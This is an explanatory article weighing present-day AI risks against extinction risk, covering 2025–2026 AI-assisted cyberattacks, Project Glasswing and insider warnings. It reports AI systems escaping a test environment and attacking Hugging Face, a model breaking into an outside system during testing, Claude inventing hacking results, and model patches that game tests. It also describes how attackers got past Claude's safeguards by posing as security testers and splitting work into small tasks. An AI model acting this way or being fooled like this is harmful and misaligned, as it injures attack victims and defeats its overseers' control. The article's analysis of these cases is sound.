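# Present-day AI risks: cyberattacks, defective products and misuse, and the case for putting them before extinction

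## What counts as a present-day AI risk, and how the dispute over attention began

Present-day AI risks, which some writers call near-term risks, are the harms that existing AI systems already cause or can be expected to cause without any large advance in their capabilities. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Public attention, research money and legislators' time are limited, and since 2023 researchers, journalists and AI companies have argued in public over which kind of risk should get priority.

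Two events in 2026 illustrate the two kinds of risk. In July, AI models at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a test environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. ABC7, in *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), put the number of attackers at about 700, based on investigations by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (2026) that the models had been communicating and cooperating before the attack. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote on the social network X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade.

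People who would put present harms first argue that these harms have known victims and workable remedies, while nobody has shown how extinction would happen. Their opponents answer that no one can undo an extinction, or that societies can work on both problems at once.

### Three ways of sorting AI risks

The simplest way to sort AI risks is by time, separating harms that happen now from harms that would need more capable systems, but the line moves as systems become more capable. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and judged that AI systems working on their own still failed reliably on longer tasks and lost track of their progress, yet by the following July, hundreds of AI systems were coordinating a break-in.

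Bengio and colleagues' report sorts AI risks into three categories by cause. More than 100 experts helped produce it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, and covers scams, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunction is harm from a system that behaves in a way neither its maker nor its user wanted. Systemic risk comes from a whole society adopting the technology, and includes lost jobs and people thinking less for themselves. (The European Union's AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most general AI models.) The categories can overlap. If a criminal sends an AI system to attack one company and it goes on to attack three others, that is both misuse and malfunction.

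The three categories are also narrower than they look, because the 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of what AI can do. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered and which include some of the complaints that critics of extinction warnings raise most often.

Sorting the risks by strength of evidence gives another order. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, for example, while the case for risks from future systems rests on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. They say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because rules made too early may be useless and hard to undo, but waiting for proof may mean acting after the damage is done. The table sorts five risks in all three ways, following their account from February 2026.

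| Risk | Time | Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams with cloned voices | Now | Misuse | Documented cases, poor data on how common they are |
| Help for novices making biological weapons | Unsettled | Misuse | Developers' tests could not rule it out |
| Invented facts and misleading advice | Now | Malfunction | Documented |
| Loss of control over AI systems | Later | Malfunction | Laboratory studies and theory; experts disagree |
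| Job losses | Perhaps beginning | Systemic | No effect on overall employment, some signs among early-career workers |

Risks with similar causes can differ in how soon they might occur. Loss of control shares a category with a chatbot that invents a fact, but Bengio and colleagues use the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, and some of the experts they cite think this could end in human extinction. The strength of the evidence also varies among misuse risks. Fraudsters have already used fake voices and videos to get executives to transfer millions, whereas several companies added safeguards against weapons-making in 2025 because they could not rule out the danger, which is much weaker evidence than an observed case. Manipulation is a present-day risk, but there is little evidence about the effect of AI-generated content outside the laboratory.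 Hundreds of millions of people now encounter such content every day, and laboratory studies find it about as persuasive as writing by non-experts.

The meaning of "present harms first" depends on how risks are sorted. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, writes that he fears people using AI to hurt and kill one another more than he fears AI wiping everyone out. This ranks risks by cause, so it would put an AI-assisted plague that may never happen ahead of a machine takeover, and it offers no particular reason to care about a chatbot's bad advice today. Sauvik Das, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who works on AI and security, similarly told ABC7 that he doubted AI could escape human control, but thought a malicious person using it to make a biological agent was a more plausible route to mass destruction.

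### Terms from security and from product law

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another customer's files. NIST, which sets technical standards for the US government, defines the word more broadly in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, including weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls. By that definition, a help desk that resets passwords for any caller also has a vulnerability. CERT/CC, which coordinates the repair of security flaws, notes that vulnerabilities can arise as early as a system's design and as late as its deployment.

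An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability in an attack, usually a piece of code or a sequence of commands. Finding a vulnerability is often easier than developing an exploit for it, and many vulnerabilities never have one. The number of newly found vulnerabilities is therefore a poor guide to the number of attacks.

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a browser or a terminal to carry out a task over many steps. The attackers in the Hugging Face case were agents. Bengio and colleagues consider agents riskier than ordinary chatbots because people have less chance to step in before an error does harm.

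Product liability law requires makers and sellers to pay for injuries that their defective products cause. An electric heater that sets fire to a bedroom is a typical case. When AI is involved, the injured person may be able to sue both the developer that built the system and the deployer that put it to use.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The owner of the burnt bedroom would have to prove that the maker was careless, for instance that it skipped a test any careful firm would have run. If the maker did everything a careful firm would do, the claim fails, even though there was a fire.

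Under strict liability, the maker pays if the product was defective and the defect caused the injury, however careful the maker was. The injured person still has to prove the defect and the causal link, and both can be hard to prove in lawsuits over AI.

A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, so every copy has it. An example is a heater designed without a switch to cut the power when it tips over. A loose wire in one heater out of thousands is a manufacturing defect instead. To identify design defects, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which brings back some of the questions about how careful the maker was that strict liability was supposed to remove.

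Under failure to warn, a maker is liable for not telling users about a danger it knew or should have known about. A well-designed heater can still need a label warning users to keep it away from curtains. An AI company could face the same claim if it knew that long conversations made its chatbot less safe and did not tell users.

### What incident databases count

Incident databases count reported events, including some that injured no one, so their totals don't directly measure which risks do the most harm. Bengio and colleagues rely on two such databases. The AI Incident Database collects reports of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which draws on news coverage and includes "hazards", or events that could lead to harm.

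The monitor has an entry for Coxon's resignation. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) contains an AI-written summary of the news and a section explaining why the monitor counts it as an incident or hazard. The OECD asks readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view. Each entry adds one to the monitor's total, whether it records a resignation or a fraud that empties a thousand bank accounts.

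The totals also miss many cases. According to Bengio and colleagues, victims of AI-enabled fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear of further harm, and so do institutions. In a survey they cite of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had used AI to make intimate images of them without their consent. That is roughly 350 people, hardly any of whom can have been in the news. Self-reports have their own weaknesses, but unlike a collection of news stories, a survey gives the share of people affected.

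Trends in these databases are not reliable either. The OECD's monthly count of events involving AI-generated content has risen steeply since 2021, but the rise could reflect more harm, more journalists covering the subject, or more people using AI. The databases are good evidence that a kind of harm occurs, and individual entries can help explain how it happened, but they cannot show which kind of harm is larger.

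### From the 2023 statement to the warnings of September 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk. In a single sentence of 22 words, the statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. A short accompanying text explained that experts still found it hard to speak up about extreme risks and that the statement was meant to make it easier.

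The signatories compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They did not rank it against fraud or biased software, but critics inferred a ranking. The main arguments emerged within two weeks. Some critics, including people at Human Rights Watch, replied that scientists should work on the known risks of AI instead of speculating. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, pointed out that some of the people warning about AI had put billions of dollars into the companies building it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, listed bias, misinformation and cyberattacks as urgent risks too and said that societies could manage several at once.

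Governments took up both sides' concerns at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England that November. They singled out risks at the frontier of AI, including misuse and loss of control, and also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. Bengio's international reports grew out of that meeting.

Researchers as well as executives worried about extinction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, recalls a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question named loss of control over AI as the cause, the figure rose to 10%. Extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction through AI in general, so the mismatch suggests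 that researchers' estimates on this subject are unreliable.

By the summer of 2026, more people inside the companies were voicing the worry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. Coxon resigned in September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and most computing-intensive stage of building a model, and he wrote in a post that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Nolan, he said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first". Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views within two days.

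Two of Coxon's former colleagues publicly backed him in posts that Axios printed in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that more senior employees were more concerned.

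These posts are good evidence of what some insiders believe, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true. Hubinger's post gave a personal estimate without a calculation to support it, and Axios took the warnings seriously but called them impossible to validate. Critics suspected a sales pitch meant to raise the companies' valuations and invite regulation that would suit the largest firms. It is hard to attribute that motive to Coxon, who told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. Hubinger and Marks still worked for a firm that was preparing to go public, though it is far from obvious that investors would pay more for shares in a company because its product might be deadly.

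Anthropic's chief executive joined in days later with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. One reason was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and this process could outpace anyone's ability to understand and control the results. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical group, attacking targets unrelated to their task. Amodei granted that the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

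That forecast does not fit neatly into a dispute between present harms and extinction, because it concerns a near-term loss measurable in dollars and starts from something that had already happened. The proposed remedies were also fairly concrete. The first was to give outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, and Anthropic promised to admit them immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then adopt common limits, and the last step would be an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

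Around the same time, Altman wrote that AI could go "very badly", and Elon Musk pointed to a 2014 post in which he had called it potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. But Das told ABC7 that media hype about existential risk was out of proportion to its likelihood, and that shortages of chips and good data would hold the models back.

The public seems to have been worried already. Franzen cites a chart by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, dated 9 September and based on about 2,300 responses, in which 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. He links the shift in opinion to the experts' warnings, but the chart came one day after Coxon's post and before Amodei's essay, so the warnings can explain at most part of the shift. Blue Rose is aligned with the Democratic Party, and a technology think tank had earlier accused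 it of asking leading questions in its AI polling. A more immediate fear was more common in the same poll, with 80% expecting extensive job losses within five to ten years.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. He still rejected a halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent full self-improvement by AI and to slow progress at the frontier more generally. The speed limits make sense mainly for someone who fears losing control of future systems. Testing also matters to someone worried about cyberattacks, because the essay says that a model's usefulness to an attacker depends on the safeguards its developer builds and on how the developer tests them.

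## Spies and extortionists who used Claude: the 2025 campaigns

In 2025 attackers got past Anthropic's safeguards and used Claude to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic described two of these campaigns at length. In August it reported on a criminal who stole data and demanded money to keep it private, and in November on an espionage operation that it attributed to the Chinese state. Both campaigns had victims, but nearly everything the public knows about them comes from Anthropic itself.

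### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions go through roughly the same stages. The attacker first works out which of an organisation's computers can be reached from the internet and what software they run. The attacker then gets in, perhaps through a vulnerability, a stolen password or an employee who trusts a fake email. The first computer reached rarely holds anything valuable, so the attacker moves through the network, collecting more passwords and looking for important databases, which security specialists call lateral movement. Finally, the attacker copies the data out and decides what to do with it.

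Much of hacking is tedious. Attackers have to read long lists of scan results, try passwords on one system after another, fix scripts that fail on the victim's machines and sort through the stolen files. An AI agent can do these chores without discovering anything new about hacking.

### Extortion: the August report

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), one criminal used Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands on a computer, in a campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a single month. They included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

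This criminal copied victims' files and threatened to publish them, rather than locking them until the victim paid, as traditional ransomware does. The criminal usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and in a few cases more. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to suggest how much to demand. It also wrote the ransom notes, which cited each victim's finances and staff numbers and included threats based on the regulations in the victim's industry. For some victims, it produced "profit plans" that listed blackmailing the organisation, selling its data and blackmailing the people named in the data as options.

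The criminal got this help partly by giving Claude Code a standing file of instructions that falsely presented the work as authorised security testing. Companies hire testers to attack their own networks, so the requests resembled ones a developer would want its model to help with.

Anthropic reported the size of the demands but not what anyone paid, so the campaign's cost is unknown. The company banned the accounts and began building a detector for this kind of activity.

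### Espionage: the November report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September. The attackers went after roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. Some press coverage reported 30 breaches, which overstates the number several times over.

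Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he could not disclose all the evidence. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*.

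The attackers had built a software framework that split each attack into small tasks and assigned them to separate copies of Claude, which ran ordinary open-source security tools. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers claimed to work for security firms carrying out defensive tests.

In one example Anthropic gave, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit, using it and exploring the network behind it. A person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude took 2 to 6 hours to copy and sort a database, with 5 to 20 minutes of human attention. Across the campaign, the company estimated from the volume and pace of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

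| Stage | Extortion campaign | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones | People chose the targets; Claude mapped their systems |
| Getting in | Claude assisted during live break-ins and disguised malicious programs | Claude found flaws and wrote exploits; a person approved their use |
| Moving through the network | Claude identified important systems and collected login details | Claude tested stolen logins; people authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
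| Taking data | Claude sorted the files, suggested ransoms and wrote the notes | Claude copied and sorted data; a person approved what to take |

AI saved labour at every stage, and in the espionage campaign Claude worked most independently when collecting data. But the 80 to 90% figure leaves out the work of building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that people did this work and that it was the hardest part of the operation. A group without engineers able to build such a framework could not have handed most of its work to Claude.

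Claude also often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But attackers can tolerate such errors fairly easily, because if four out of ten passwords fail, they can still use the other six.

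### What security researchers doubted

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the November report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the internet addresses an attacker used, that let other organisations check whether they are victims too. He also wrote that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things" that defenders could already detect. A security consultant quoted in The Stack, who summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value", also complained about the missing indicators.

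Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them to the general public. Sharing them this way may have helped some defenders, but it did not let independent researchers check the story. The two sides disagreed less about the techniques than it seemed. Anthropic's report had acknowledged that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, but the company thought it was new for a model to operate them.

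Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had reacted to the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. Meta competes with Anthropic, so LeCun was not neutral either. A commercial motive is a good reason to want outside confirmation, but the report also included details that a pure advertisement would have left out, such as how the attackers fooled Claude and how often Claude's findings were wrong.

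Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group wanting to hack autonomously would probably build something in-house rather than use an American company's closely watched model. She suspected that the group behind this campaign wanted people to notice. If she is right, the campaign is poor evidence of how state hackers normally use AI, and more typical operations would run on models that Anthropic cannot monitor.

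Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited the company for disclosing the attacks. But she pointed out that nobody outside it knew which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done.

### Uplift

Easterly was asking about uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it. Suppose a gang that breaks into five companies a year starts using an AI agent and then breaks into eight a year. The agent took part in all eight break-ins, but the uplift is three. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from September, defines uplift in much the same way and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of attacks.

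Measuring uplift requires a comparison. Researchers could give two groups of equally skilled people the same practice network, let only one group use AI, and compare how far each gets. A company's logs cover only the attackers who used its model. They can show in detail what Claude did for an attacker, but not what that attacker would have done with older automated tools, a competitor's model or a few more colleagues.

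The logs are also a skewed sample. They cover only Claude, and Anthropic can report only on the accounts it catches. It then picks the ones worth writing about. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse".

Klein guessed that the espionage operation would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, which is the nearest thing to a measurement of uplift in the 2025 campaigns. The same saving in labour could mean very different amounts of uplift for different attackers. A state intelligence service can presumably find ten more hackers, so Claude may have saved it money without changing whom it could attack. A criminal working alone might be unable to attack 17 organisations without that extra labour.

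### Attackers' use of AI in 2026

Anthropic's later figures suggest that the two campaigns were unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the account holders had used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 6.5% had used it to move through a victim's network. Most of these attackers wanted help with preparation, and either did the work inside the network without Claude or never got that far.

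The same analysis gave each account a risk score, and the share with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. This rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of it, and they included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. The score is partly based on Anthropic's own judgement of how much the model contributed, so it cannot settle how much the model increased attackers' abilities. It also does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

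The espionage group got the maximum score of 100 even though its range of techniques was comparable to that of dozens of medium-risk accounts. Its framework set it apart. By September 2026 that advantage had become much less rare, because free programs such as PentAGI now supplied much of the same machinery to anyone who downloaded them. Anthropic found similar methods in every class of attacker it investigated:

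- A Russian-speaking espionage group, which Anthropic links to the state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software recognised its malicious programs, AI agents rewrote them until it no longer did.
- Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another case they went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.
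- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted roughly 50 organisations and kept agents searching for unknown software flaws while its members were away.
- A lone French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics. The activist then published a search engine where anyone could look up people associated with a political movement by name.

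The activist's higher success rate, one in three compared with "a handful" out of 30, does not show that AI got better at hacking, because political parties and small media outlets are probably easier to break into than large technology companies. The activist ran the campaign for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so those customers paid for the computing and the traffic appeared to be theirs.

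People still made the decisions they cared about most, such as whom to attack and how to make money from the results. Anthropic says several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. None of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The cyber cases involved only the company's less powerful models, not Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted because of its skill at finding software flaws.

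Google provides a second source of evidence, with different gaps. Its analysts study misuse of Google's own Gemini models and also draw on the work of Mandiant, a Google unit that investigates break-ins for the victims. By starting from a victim's network, investigators can find an attacker regardless of which AI model the attacker used.

Google's findings show a similar trend. In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report by its Threat Intelligence Group, described productivity gains in attackers' research, deception and malware development. The May edition described "industrial-scale application" of AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, published the same month, described an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google believed AI had helped develop the exploit, the first such case it had identified.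 The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thought it may have prevented this. In September, CyberInsider reported that Google's analysts had described a criminal who used several AI agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in under six hours.

Then in November Google reported what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watches for patches to widely used software, works out which flaw each patch fixes, and attacks computers that have not installed it. Comments in the code were in Russian, and the stolen data came from French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a group or a state. Somebody still had to build and start the system, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, but nobody had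 to approve each attack.

The scale of the damage is unclear. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, according to Matthews (2026) in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. Google also had a commercial interest, since its post from the same day, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promoted its AI security product.

By Google's broader count, attackers exploited 22 flaws unknown to the software's makers in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise is suggestive, but the count includes attacks made without AI, and a single month can be a fluke. Counts of exploits can also overstate the threat. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto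 reports that most were probably AI-written and did not work.

John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told Matthews that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale. So installing patches promptly is still a good defence for most organisations, but they have less time to do it.

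## Claude Mythos and the race to repair software flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general sale because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

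Anthropic instead gave the model to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven large organisations joined at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software got access too. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers patched both. But the public could not try the model, and Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who thought it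 "smells overhyped". The sceptic accepted some of the results but wanted to know how much people had helped the model.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on 22 May, reported that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. It said the model was still not available to the public because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was opening the programme to about 150 more organisations.

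A week later Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. Its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5, released at the same time, later broke into a real outside system during a security test.

### Why attackers and defenders want the same model

If a program sets aside room for 32 characters of a user's name but never checks the name's length, a longer name spills into neighbouring memory and can overwrite data the program relies on. A defender who notices this can add a line that rejects long names, while an attacker can write a name whose extra characters make the computer run the attacker's commands. Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws it has found lists one of roughly this kind in OpenSC, a program for smart cards, where the space was 32 bytes (Anthropic, 2026).

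Writing exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and spares the maintainer from investigating a false alarm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, partly attributes the model's low rate of false alarms to this skill. Two Glasswing partners, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, also found that the model could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. This helped them decide which minor flaws to fix.

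A developer therefore cannot make such a model safe by removing only the dangerous skill. The developer can try to judge who is asking, but the attackers who misused Claude in 2025 posed as security testers.

Once a flaw is known, defenders have more work left than attackers. They have to write a fix and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that hasn't been patched. Anthropic is optimistic about the long run because developers will be able to catch flaws before they release their software. It worries about the period before that, when people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly.

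### From discovery to attack

Someone who finds a flaw in another project's software has to check that it is real before reporting it privately to the maintainers, who in open-source projects are often volunteers. The maintainers write, test and release a patch, which everyone who runs the software then has to install. By convention the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if one arrives sooner. The flaw usually gets an entry, known as a CVE, in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.

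Publication helps attackers too, because a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. The automated attack that Google reported in November relied on this. *Google*, a news story for The Record (Greig, 2026), describes an earlier case, in which an AI research agent found a flaw in software from BeyondTrust. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more within seven days. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that Moody's had found exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

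In its May report, Anthropic attributed the delay to checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported in open-source software. The dashboard covers flaws of every severity, and its figures as of 2 November were as follows.

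| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Only 13% of the candidates had reached a maintainer. More than 3,200 of those reports went out without an outside review, and the other 1,862 came from confirmed findings. About 4,100 more confirmed findings had not been reported. Some were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks the capacity to report many real bugs. Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them.

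AI might eventually speed up the repairs as well. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every known route to a flaw without changing how the program behaved. Often they blocked some routes and left others open, or added a check that made the tests pass without removing the cause. The researchers chose hard cases, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

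Companies repairing their own code have moved much faster than volunteers. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used Claude to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft's customers are protected only once they install the fixes. Wilson's *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* (2026) cautions that such totals do little to help defenders manage risk, because some bugs are much easier to exploit than others.

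### The dispute over Anthropic's ledger

Alongside the dashboard, Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a coded fingerprint of the finding. When Anthropic later publishes the details, outsiders can check them against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed them.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reviewed the ledger and called the results "a staggering failure". In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 flaws had gone to maintainers without a recorded fix, and 193 were waiting for Anthropic to report them. The remaining entries were duplicates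 or withdrawn.

The ledger's count of fixes is almost certainly too low, since Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patched flaws on the same date. Garrity (2026) had noticed the mismatch earlier in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. The dashboard's figure then rose by 208 and the ledger's by 15, so the apparent standstill may mostly reflect how fixes are recorded. Anthropic keeps those records, however, and had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the story appeared.

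Garrity also compared the fixes with all 37,966 findings, which makes the programme look worse than it was. That total counts candidates, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone has checked it. Maintainers cannot fix flaws that have not been reported to them. Even of the roughly 5,100 findings they had received, they had patched only between 4% and 12%, depending on which of Anthropic's two figures is right.

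Garrity also seems to have misread the jump from two duplicates to more than 1,600 as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. His worry does have some support elsewhere in the data, because by September at least 18 flaws had received patches before Anthropic reported them.

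The ledger also leaves out much of Glasswing. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, it covers only the open-source flaws Anthropic reports itself, not those that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. The missing fixes are a reason to distrust the ledger as a measure of the whole programme, but they don't prove that the programme went well, because nobody outside the partner companies can check most of their results.

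Critics have a stronger case about the quality of the reports. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will probably never fix. Claude also often rated flaws as more severe than maintainers did. Among findings that both had rated by September, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%.

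Anthropic has responded to the shortage of reviewers by passing some of the checking to maintainers. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced free scans for projects that sign up. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34, curl's team judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as real but minor, and had yet to assess nine. Curl is unusually well checked, so other projects may get more from a scan, but reviewing 19 wrong reports is still a real burden for a volunteer with a backlog.

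### What a doubled total means

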